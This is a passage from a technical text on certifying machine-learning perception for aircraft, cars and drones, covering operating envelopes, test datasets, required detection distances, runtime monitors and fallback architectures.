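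EASA wants training and test data to be complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the domain. Representative data also match how often each condition occurs in operation, so a dataset can be complete without being representative.

Daedalean's data met neither standard fully. The team had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports, mostly from approaches at 3.5 to 4.5 degrees and close to the centre line. That is reasonable, because most real approaches look like this. But few images were both steep and far to one side, or both close to the runway and at a large azimuth, and tests of one condition at a time miss these combinations. The team also had no images of runways wider than 50 metres or of desert surroundings, and needed more images taken in poor weather.

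The earlier figure of about 700 covered cells out of 1,000 comes from dividing each of three position measurements into ten intervals. Adding azimuth, pitch and roll would make a million cells, and 200,000 images could cover at most a fifth of them. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the list of variables and the size of the intervals.

EASA says that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Companies can use its objectives to prepare for approval until formal rules are available, which EASA plans for a later phase. Issue 02 covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2), and leaves advanced automation (Level 3) to a later document. The landing system falls under Level 1 when it advises a pilot, but under Levels 2 to 3 when it steers the aircraft itself. The envelope is the same in both cases, but the consequences of an error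 differ. Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as "major" with a pilot on board and "catastrophic" without one.

### LARD 2.0 and parallel runways

Few open datasets contain real images of runways from the air, so researchers rely heavily on synthetic ones. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revises one of these synthetic datasets, LARD, along with its ODD. The original LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Its method of sampling aircraft positions also produced unrealistic approaches.

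The new version has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 major airports, from three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. Its approach region runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. The table compares this region with Daedalean's, using heights above the runway and ignoring the 100-foot minimum.

| | Visual Landing System | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at 3,704 m | 164 to 527 m | 126 to 365 m |
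| Sideways offset at 3,704 m | up to 499 m | up to 194 m |
| Height at 556 m | 26 to 85 m | 27 to 78 m |
| Sideways offset at 556 m | up to 224 m | up to 29 m |

The lateral limits are 5 and 3 degrees, but LARD 2.0 measures its angle from the threshold, so its region is nearly eight times narrower close to the runway. Its limits on orientation also depend on distance. The aircraft may roll up to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 metres, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees closer in, whereas Daedalean allows 30 degrees throughout.

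The narrower region helps with the problem at Vero Beach. Bougacha and colleagues label each runway in an image as inside the ODD only if the aircraft is within that runway's approach region. Suppose two parallel runways are 300 metres apart, with their thresholds level, and an aircraft is approaching one along its centre line. Under LARD 2.0's lateral limit, the other runway drops out of the ODD at about 5.7 km. Under Daedalean's limit, both runways count as valid targets until the aircraft is 1.4 km away.

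A runway that has just left the region still looks almost the same to the camera, so treating its detection as a plain error would be odd. Bougacha and colleagues therefore add a band of near misses around the region, called the Extended ODD, and a version of average precision that accounts for it. The band also suits the data because runway locations differ by a few metres between imagery sources, which can move a position near the edge from inside the region to outside.

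LARD 2.0 makes the opposite trade-off from Daedalean's data. It draws positions uniformly from each part of the region, which covers the edges well but doesn't match how often pilots fly there. An average score on the dataset therefore doesn't predict the average in service. Half of the airports are kept out of training and used for testing, so the dataset can be used to measure the drop in performance on unfamiliar runways. Bougacha and colleagues kept the original restriction to optimal weather, which rules out testing the effect of dusk or haze, but they note that the flight simulators could supply harder conditions in future.

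Image resolution also limits the maximum range. The images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, so a 45-metre runway is less than 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres. Bougacha and colleagues chose the image size so that runways would still be recognizable at that distance, but measuring a position from a runway takes more detail than recognizing it.

### After touchdown

The FAA's recent work includes a different way to argue that a learned system is safe. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards don't suit. It requires evidence of three properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means anything in the system beyond the specification does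 no unacceptable harm.

Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, so neither envelope covers the stretch from Daedalean's near limit to touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a failure could be catastrophic.

The networks come from earlier research and use simulated images of one runway, shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. The table gives their combined squared error in position and heading, so lower is better.

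| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

All the images show the same runway, and a change of light alone multiplied the error of the network trained on morning images by 45. Training on all four conditions removed most of that increase, but the error was still four to six times as large at night as by day. The three cameras would offer little protection if their networks shared this weakness, because darkness would affect all of them at the same time.

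These numbers don't describe a real aircraft, and neither FAA report sets FAA policy. But the framework refers to foreseeable conditions, and it is foreseeable that a flight will run late and arrive at dusk. A safety case that excludes dusk from the envelope therefore also has to explain what happens when an aircraft arrives then.

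## Deciding whether the system is good enough for the task

To decide whether to deploy a system, an engineer compares its reliable detection distance with the distance at which the task requires the object to be detected. The reliable detection distance must exceed the required distance by a margin that covers the errors in both.

### How far ahead a car has to see

A car that has to stop for a pedestrian first travels at full speed, v, for a short delay, t, while its computer processes the image and its brakes build up pressure. It then slows at a rate a. Its average speed while braking is v ÷ 2 and it brakes for v ÷ a seconds, so:

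required distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 21 metres, covering 7 during the delay and 14 while braking. At 100 km/h it takes 69 metres to stop, because the braking distance quadruples when the speed doubles.

Solving the same equation for v gives the highest speed that a reliable detection distance d supports:

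v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A reliable 50 metres supports about 83 km/h, and 20 metres supports about 49 km/h.

Most systems don't brake for a single detection, because too many would be false alarms. If the software waits for five detections in a row at ten frames per second, the last comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and at 83 km/h the car travels 9 metres in that time. The table shows how this delay affects the permitted speed, and includes the case of a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

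| Reliable detection distance | 0.5 s delay | With five-frame confirmation | With confirmation, on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 42 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 75 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 114 km/h | 90 km/h |

Confirmation also lowers recall. A detector that finds a person in 95% of frames finds them in five consecutive frames only 77% of the time, if its misses are independent. It's therefore safer to measure the distance at which the whole system confirms a pedestrian. That measurement already includes the 0.4 seconds, so subtracting it would count the delay twice.

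The reliable distance also has to come from a demanding recall requirement, so a Perception Characteristics Distance set at a 50% probability won't do.

Calculating the margin by putting cautious values into the formula is better than adding a round percentage, because it shows what the margin covers. At 60 km/h, a delay of 0.9 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² give a required distance of 35 metres. If the delay could reach 1.1 seconds and worn tyres could reduce braking to 6 m/s², the required distance is 41 metres.

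### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), the US rule on automatic emergency braking, requires a car in track tests to warn its driver and brake by itself without touching the dummy or vehicle in front of it. The rule does not set a detection distance. The pedestrian tests below come from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The last two columns apply the stopping formula at the highest closing speed in each test, with braking at 7 m/s². For the adult walking ahead at 5 km/h, the closing speed is 60 km/h, because the car only has to slow to walking pace.

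| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Light | Distance needed, 0.5 s delay | Distance needed, 0.9 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | day, low beams, high beams | 28 m | 35 m |
| Adult crossing from the left, faster | 10–60 km/h | day | 28 m | 35 m |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | day | 21 m | 26 m |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | day, low beams, high beams | 24 m | 30 m |
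| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | day, low beams, high beams | 28 m | 35 m |

The day tests require at least 2,000 lux at the road surface. The dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux (roughly the light of a full moon), not counting light from the car's own headlamps.

A longer detection range does not help with the child, because parked cars block the camera's view. The child walks at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's path, and the parked cars can be as close as 2.2 metres to that line. A camera in the middle of the windscreen therefore first sees the child about 2.3 metres from the line, 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, the car is then about 23 metres away. A car with a 0.5-second delay can stop in 21 metres, but one with a 0.9-second delay needs 26. The maker of the second car would have to shorten the delay or make the car brake harder, and the track's dry, high-grip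 surface allows harder braking.

The standard also requires automatic braking at speeds well above those tested, up to 73 km/h for pedestrians and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead. At 73 km/h, with a 0.9-second delay, the formula gives 48 metres, close to the 50 metres that Arbez and colleagues derived from the American rules. But the no-contact requirement applies only in the tests. For a stopped vehicle, the tests go up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing and 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Avoiding a stopped vehicle at 145 km/h would require 136 metres even with the shorter delay.

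Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic braking under a voluntary commitment, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). FMVSS 127 would set a minimum level of performance for these systems, and many cars don't yet meet it at night. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the standard, tested five cars before issuing it. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, a Toyota Corolla Hybrid passed every pedestrian test at top speed, and the other four cars each failed at least one night test on low beams.

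The date the standard becomes binding is uncertain. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze had left car makers uncertain about the standard. As of early December 2026, the legal deadline is still 1 September 2029, but on 24 November NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

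### Closing speed and detection range in the air

When a drone has to avoid another aircraft, both are moving, and the drone usually steers aside instead of stopping. The formula becomes:

required range = closing speed × (time to detect and decide + time to get clear)

The standard for this task, ASTM F3442, covers small drones that meet crewed aircraft in lower-risk airspace, typically below about 1,200 feet (ASTM, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, 2025). It sets safety thresholds and leaves the choice of sensors to the designer, according to the preview of the previous edition (ASTM, 2023). The designer then has to find a detection range that leaves the drone enough time to stay "well clear", which means keeping a set separation from the other aircraft.

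One of the thresholds is a risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) gives the limit in the 2020 edition as 0.30 for crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position by ADS-B radio. It concludes that encounters with drones that meet this limit would be at least as safe as encounters between crewed aircraft whose pilots rely on sight to avoid each other.

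*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) works through the range calculation for a camera system carried by a drone. From performance figures tied to the ASTM standard, it finds that the system tracks an aircraft with 95% probability once the aircraft covers 14 pixels along its frontal diagonal. With the system's lens, an aircraft covers 14 pixels at a range of 163.2 times the length of that diagonal. The table gives the paper's results for the two drones that played the intruder, and adds the Bell 407 helicopter, on which the 14-pixel figure is based, assuming a closing speed of 80 m/s.

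| Intruder | Reliable distance | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-rotor drone | 287 m | 20 m/s | 14.35 s |
| Larger winged drone | 525 m | 40 m/s | 13.12 s |
| Bell 407 helicopter | 697 m | 80 m/s | 8.7 s |

The larger, winged drone is visible from almost twice as far as the six-rotor one, but its higher speed leaves slightly less time before a collision. The drone using the system has to detect the other aircraft, decide what to do and move away within that time. Suppose it has to get 150 metres from the other aircraft's path and can fly sideways at 15 m/s. The manoeuvre then takes 10 seconds, which leaves about 4 seconds to detect and decide for the six-rotor drone and 3 for the winged one. For the helicopter, the manoeuvre alone takes longer than the time available. The required range would be at least 800 metres, so this combination would fail.

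The 14-pixel threshold comes from a helicopter, and a small drone with a different shape may need more pixels. Range in one direction isn't enough, because a faster aircraft can approach from the side or from behind. In the simulations in ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021), range and field of view were the sensor properties that mattered most for staying well clear. The drone's own speed and the time it took to begin a manoeuvre also had a strong effect.

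### A drone that can't fly low enough

For a search drone, the lowest safe flying height sets the required distance. Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *HEROIC*, built this comparison into a simulated team of one drone and one walking robot that look for missing people. They matched 64,000 detections to the true positions of objects and found that their software could not tell real targets from false alarms when they were less than 20 pixels tall, but could do so reliably by 30 pixels. They therefore calculate the drone's maximum range from the pixel formula, with a 30-pixel minimum.

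The drone's camera has a focal length of only 244 pixels. A 15-metre church is detectable from up to 122 metres away, and a standing person from up to 13.8 metres. If rubble hides 70% of the person, that range falls to 4.2 metres.

The drone can't simply fly at its maximum range, because it would then detect only what was directly below it. At a lower height h it can search a circle on the ground with this radius:

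search radius = √(maximum range² − h²)

Chauhan and colleagues choose the height at which this circle just fills the camera's vertical view. For a standing person, that height is about 9.9 metres and the search radius is 9.7 metres. The drone must fly between 6 and 25 metres. If the search radius at the drone's lowest permitted height is under 2 metres, the software marks the drone "blind" for that target and stops using it as a searcher.

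With a 6-metre minimum, the drone becomes blind when the maximum range drops below 6.3 metres, which means that less than about 46% of a person is visible. (Chauhan and colleagues nevertheless list their whole collapsed-house scenario, where victims are 30% to 55% visible, as blind.)

A drone that can't see the victim can still see large objects, so it takes on other jobs. It points out damaged buildings and rubble piles where a victim might be, follows the walking robot, and maps a route when the robot gets stuck. In 300 simplified simulations of the collapsed house, the team reached the victim 82% of the time. Without the change of role, it succeeded in 42 fewer missions, a drop of 14 percentage points, and keeping the old role helped in none of them. In scenarios where the drone could see the target, the rule never changed its role. The new jobs don't help if the drone can't see anything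 useful. In a more detailed simulation of a hiker under dense forest, a fixed back-and-forth search succeeded in 76% of missions and HEROIC in 72%.

The calculation overestimates how many pixels a person covers when seen from above. It uses the person's full height, but at the edge of the search circle the drone looks down at about 45 degrees, so a standing person covers only 21 pixels. Directly below the drone, shoulders half a metre wide cover 12 pixels. The team's measurements show that the software does little better than chance at those sizes. A person lying on the ground would be easier to see from overhead.

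The pixel minimum for one detector doesn't necessarily transfer to another. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, use a published minimum of 80 square pixels for a swimmer, or about 21 pixels by 4 for their assumed body shape. They calculate the image size needed to meet it at each altitude, then shrink larger images to save computing time. Their more detailed setting kept images from the main drone above the minimum at every altitude and ran three times as fast as processing every image at full size. But average precision over all objects fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so a system can meet a pixel minimum and still lose accuracy.

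### Working back from the controller

A landing system's position estimate must be accurate enough for the autopilot, but the required accuracy isn't obvious. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the autopilot's stability.

Suppose an aircraft is 10 metres to the right of its path, and the autopilot steers left at a rate proportional to the estimated offset. If the estimate is wrong by less than 10 metres, it still has the correct sign and the aircraft moves closer to the path. At an offset of 4 metres, the error must be below 4 metres. The tolerable error therefore depends on where the aircraft is, and a single accuracy requirement for the whole approach would be stricter than necessary in some places.

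To handle a real aircraft, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If it always decreases, the aircraft ends up near the path. A Lyapunov perception contract is a set of permitted estimates for each true position, subject to two conditions:

- *Conformance:* in every environment considered, the network's estimate falls inside the set.
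- *Correctness:* whichever estimate in the set the network produces, the Lyapunov function decreases until the aircraft is within the target error.

A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. The algorithm starts with a wide range of environments, collects the network's estimates, and fits a set around them. It then checks mathematically whether the Lyapunov function decreases throughout. If it doesn't, the algorithm narrows the range towards normal conditions, such as clear light without snow, and tries again. The range that passes the check is the operational design domain.

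Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated landing approach that begins 2.3 km out on a 3-degree slope and has to end within 3.6 metres of the intended path. They varied brightness and the sun's position in a simulator, and brightness and snow cover in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. In both cases the algorithm found a set of conditions in which the landing was stable, but the set was not convex, so lighting conditions between two safe ones can be unsafe. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could therefore include unsafe combinations.

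The result is weaker than the word "contract" suggests. The stability proof needs every estimate to fall inside the set, but sampling can show only that a chosen share of them do. The algorithm uses this many samples:

n = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

δ is the permitted chance of being wrong, and ε is the gap allowed between the observed share and the true one. With δ = 5% and ε = 1 percentage point, n is about 15,000. Strictly, the formula holds only for a set fixed in advance, but the algorithm fits the set to the same samples. The simplified equations of motion also leave out wind. The method is still useful for setting a requirement, because it replaces a guessed accuracy target with one derived from what the autopilot can tolerate.

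### The argument for deployment

All of these cases rest on the same argument. A system is good enough for a task if four premises are true:

1. The tests represent the operation.
2. The performance bound holds throughout the envelope.
3. The requirement is right, so that a system that meets it is safe enough.
4. The system, or someone supervising it, notices when it leaves the envelope.

The fourth depends on monitoring during operation. FMVSS 127 requires a limited form of this monitoring, a warning light that comes on when the car detects a malfunction or a blocked sensor. The other three can be challenged before deployment.

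**Do the tests represent operating conditions?** No test programme covers every condition the system will meet in service, and the omissions are often the hard cases. NHTSA runs the FMVSS 127 tests on a dry road, with no rain or fog and without a low sun ahead of or behind the car. It tests braking for other vehicles only by day, although 43% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in the dark, according to the agency's figures in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. It runs no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, which excludes dusk and most lit streets.

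One response is to narrow the claim. The final rule requires the braking to work only in the conditions of the track tests, so the standard doesn't cover rain. That makes the claim defensible, but the cars will still be driven in rain, and something else has to keep them safe then. Narrowing the claim also works only for conditions that somebody thought to list. For everything else, the best available protection is to draw test sites at random from the places where the system will operate. One site isn't enough, because false alarms can exceed their target at new locations, as they did with the mountain-search detectors.

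**Does the bound hold throughout the envelope?** Even a test of every combination of distance, angle and light averages over the people in each combination. Suppose 3% of pedestrians wear or carry something that the network never recognizes. A test of 59 random pedestrians would include none of them 17% of the time. The resulting floor of 95% recall would be true for pedestrians overall, but every car running that network would miss the 3% every time.

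Testers can look for such groups deliberately by running separate tests for wheelchair users, people carrying large objects and anyone else they suspect the network might miss. They can also add a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar. FMVSS 127 lets NHTSA test at any speed in the permitted range, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to a few known speeds. But its pedestrian tests use only one type of adult dummy and one type of child dummy. No list of groups is complete, so this premise is the hardest of the three to establish and should get most of the testing budget.

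A required distance is incomplete without a required success rate at that distance, and the acceptable rate depends on what the system is for. A recall of 95% could be enough for an emergency brake that backs up a human driver, but too low for a driverless shuttle. If the shuttle has to stop for 10,000 pedestrians a year, it would detect 500 of them too late. A driver who meets the same number of pedestrians and overlooks one in 1,000 would need the emergency brake ten times a year. The brake would fail about once every two years if its misses were unrelated to the driver's, though they probably aren't, because darkness affects both.

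The requirement can also leave out the harm caused by false detections. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and lowering the decision threshold to increase detection distance makes this more likely. FMVSS 127 has only two tests for false braking, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between two parked cars. In its November proposal, NHTSA asks for comments and data on false braking.

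The answer is to derive the requirement from the harm, as the drone standard does with its risk ratio, and to make pessimistic assumptions where the facts are uncertain. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) sets a strict requirement of this kind for a drone that dodged thrown balls. It calculates the required distance as if each ball were heading straight for the drone's centre and the drone didn't brake.

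| Flights | Detected beyond the required distance | Ball avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Outdoors, hovering | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Outdoors, flying forward | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The drone avoided the ball in all 12 flights that failed the condition. Meeting the condition is sufficient for safety under its assumptions, but it isn't necessary. A designer whose system fails a strict requirement can therefore argue for a more realistic one, but should support the argument with a better model of the task and new tests. The 12 successes alone don't justify relaxing the requirement, since by the zero-miss rule they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

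### Deploy, restrict or refuse

If the premises hold, comparing the distances leads to one of three decisions. Suppose a shuttle's detector has a reliable distance of 50 metres by day and 20 metres at night, and the engineers use the earlier cautious values of a 1.1-second delay and braking at 6 m/s².

| Job | Required distance | Reliable distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town route at 40 km/h, day | 23 m | 50 m | deploy |
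| Town route at 40 km/h, night | 23 m | 20 m | limit the speed to 35 km/h (19 m) |
| Motorway at 110 km/h, day | 111 m | 50 m | refuse |

Tighter limits are worth having only if the task still makes sense within them. A night shuttle limited to 35 km/h is still useful. On the motorway, the detector supports only 68 km/h, and a shuttle driving that slowly among much faster traffic would create a new danger.

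A refusal should also record its reason, because the reason determines what to do next. If the floor is low because the engineers ran too few tests, more tests may raise it. If they ran enough tests but the detector still misses too many people, it needs better training or a better camera. If the performance ceiling is below the requirement, as for the drone looking for millimetre-sized lesions from 30 metres up, more tests or training will not help.

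## Staying inside the envelope and switching to a fallback

The argument for deployment assumes that the system, or someone supervising it, will notice when it leaves its envelope. This is hard when the limit is a detection distance. The night shuttle's detector, for example, is reliable up to 20 metres. The software can estimate the distance to each pedestrian the detector finds and compare it with that limit, but a missed pedestrian has no bounding box, so there is no distance to compare and the check raises no alarm.

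Engineers therefore restate the limit in quantities the system can measure whether or not it detects anything. The shuttle's limit becomes its night speed cap of 35 km/h, which the software can apply by measuring the ambient light. If a drone's camera points straight down, the people below are about as far away as the ground, so a limit on distance becomes a limit on altitude. An aircraft can compare its position from satellite navigation with the position of a runway on a map.

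### Checking the operating conditions

A component that makes such checks during operation is called a runtime monitor. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested in flight. It is meant for an air taxi that may land only if nobody is standing on the landing pad. In the tests, a six-rotor drone carried the camera and mannequins stood in for people.

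The monitor treats the person detector as reliable only at heights of 20 to 50 metres, at speeds up to 10 m/s, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and inside a mapped part of the airfield. It calculates height above ground by subtracting the mapped terrain height from the satellite-navigation altitude.

The team made 12 flights, some deliberately outside these limits, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Precision in the table is the share of the detector's reports that were correct.

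| Images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Within the limits only | 87% | 96% |

The limits removed many of the detector's failures, but the flights can't show whether the limits were set at the right values. Torens and colleagues chose them using the available training data and engineering judgement. They planned no flights at heights between 40 and 80 metres, at speeds between 5 and 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted between 0 and 45 degrees. Recall at the 50-metre limit is therefore unknown. Within the limits, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and this monitor cannot detect those misses.

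### Checking for unfamiliar images

A drone can be at the right height and speed and still have a dirty lens, so DLR's second monitor checks the image itself. It calculates the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and share of pixels that lie on an edge, then compares these values with those of the training images. If a value is rare or absent in the training set, the image is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the network has had little training on images like it.

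For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, so they were useless for detecting this fault. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image. But another fault might leave all four measures unchanged.

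The designer also has to decide how rare an image must be before the system discards it. A stricter cutoff discards more bad images, but it also leaves the air taxi without a working detector more often.

### A consistency check for runways

A consistency check tests whether the network's answer is physically possible. One such check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), comes from satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With five or more, it can test whether all the signals fit a single position, and a faulty signal shows up as a disagreement.

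*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts the idea to a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image:

1. The network predicts two coordinates for each corner, eight in total, with a standard deviation for each.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation (six numbers) that best fit the eight coordinates, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
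3. From that position, it calculates where the corners should appear, using their true locations on the ground.
4. It takes the difference between each predicted coordinate and the calculated one, divides it by the standard deviation, squares the result, and adds up all eight.
5. If the sum is above a threshold, the system rejects the whole measurement.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the standard deviations that the network predicts, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The chance that a good measurement exceeds a threshold T is then e^(−T/2), so a threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good measurements. (The algorithm as printed would reject the measurements with the highest probability density, which are the ones that fit best. The accompanying text describes the test given here.)

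On 1,261 validation images, the sums closely matched the theoretical distribution. The researchers then simulated a mistake in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits a runway of that shape, and the sums for the faulty measurements were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tried only this one size of error, so the smallest error the check would catch is unknown.

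The fit has eight measurements and six unknowns, so many corner errors look the same as a change in the aircraft's position. If all four corners shift together, the fit can be perfect even though the position is wrong, and the paper acknowledges that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. For example, if the network marks the corners of the wrong parallel runway, and both runways have the same length and width, a position fits exactly and the check passes. Comparing that position with the aircraft's satellite position could catch the mistake, because the two would differ by the distance between the runways.

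The check also relies on the predicted standard deviations, which were slightly too small in the validation. The researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold meant to reject 1% of good measurements would reject about 4%. The problem could be much worse on unfamiliar runways, where Daedalean's landing network, partway through its training, badly underestimated its errors. With such a network, the check would reject many usable measurements. Standard deviations that are too large let faults through.

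The validation images were a random fifth of the dataset, so they probably show many of the runways the network trained on. The researchers also say the method still needs validation on real-world images.

### What monitoring costs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on one task, finding the runway in an image. The team trained a small detector on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 more, which showed 79 new runways. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within a normal landing region. The second uses DLR's four image measures. The third checks values inside the network against their ranges when the detector was right. Dario and colleagues put consistency checks in the same category as the third monitor, because both examine the network's response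 to the image.

An image counted as an error if it produced a miss or a false alarm, and a box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to be correct. The table's last column is derived from the published figures.

| Monitors | Errors accepted, share of all images | Correct results rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
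| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three complement each other, but add that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. The last column is less encouraging. The three monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the accepted errors from 20.2% to 12.0%, and the monitors reduced them only slightly further, to 10.5%.

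One likely reason is that the landing region describes how aircraft normally land, not where this detector works. The network often finds the runway from just outside the region and often fails inside it. DLR's limits did better partly because the test flights went far beyond them. An operating-conditions monitor is therefore most useful when its limits come from measured performance.

In a second experiment, the team degraded the same images but left the position data unchanged, so the first monitor could not have noticed. These are three of the 15 degradations:

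| Degradation | Errors with no monitor | Errors accepted by the unfamiliar-image check | Correct results it rejected | Errors accepted by the internal-values check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

The unfamiliar-image check rejected every noisy image. It also rejected 95% of the foggy ones, although the detector was right on 71% of them. With medium frosted blur, it rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as for undegraded ones, even though the detector's error rate nearly doubled. The check's four simple image measures evidently don't capture this kind of blur. Engineers therefore have to test a monitor on each fault they expect before relying on it, just as they test the detector.

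### Four kinds of fallback

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. The options differ in how much of the job they preserve.

| Fallback | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or move closer | a shuttle drops to 35 km/h at night | a tested floor at the shorter distance |
| Use a simpler sensor or algorithm | a lidar looks for reflective strips | causes of failure that differ from the network's |
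| Hand over to a person | a pilot takes control | a warning in time, and a problem the person can see |
| Stop | an air taxi hovers or aborts its landing | a safe place or state to wait in |

A system can try these in order, starting with the one that preserves the most of its job. Moving closer puts more pixels on the target, but it doesn't help if the problem is darkness or a dirty lens. Stopping is simple for a shuttle on an empty street and much harder for anything in the air. An air taxi that falsely detects a person can hover or fly to another pad, but both drain its battery. Torens and colleagues point out that repeated false detections, whether accidental or caused by an attack, could exhaust the alternatives and become dangerous too.

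### Runtime assurance

The standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system while it is safe to do so. A simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as the backup, and a switch selects between the two. The safety case then depends on the simple controller and the switch, so engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

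The aircraft standard ASTM F3269-21 calls the same pattern runtime assurance. A safety monitor checks the output of the complex function, and if that output crosses a preset threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. This works well for a flight controller because the monitor can calculate whether a command would take the aircraft somewhere unsafe. Checking outputs is less effective for a person detector, because "nobody on the landing pad" is plausible even when it is wrong. Torens and colleagues therefore extend the pattern to the inputs, and their switch uses the detector only while the checks by both of DLR's monitors pass.

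The standard leaves the designer to choose the thresholds and decide when to switch. The switch has to happen early enough for the recovery function to work. If a shuttle needs 20 metres to stop, an alarm with 15 metres to go comes too late. The designer also has to decide whether the learned component may take over again after an alarm. Forbidding this could mean that one bad image ends the component's use for the whole flight, but allowing it can cause control to switch repeatedly back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

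DLR has not yet tested the whole chain. In the flight tests, the monitors switched on a warning light and counted the rejected images, but were not connected to the autopilot. The fallback was a human pilot, who could always see the camera image.

### Safety nets

A safety net offers a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of problems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) applies the method to collision avoidance between aircraft. The original system looks up its advice, such as "turn left", in a table with an entry for each combination of range, bearing, heading and so on. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

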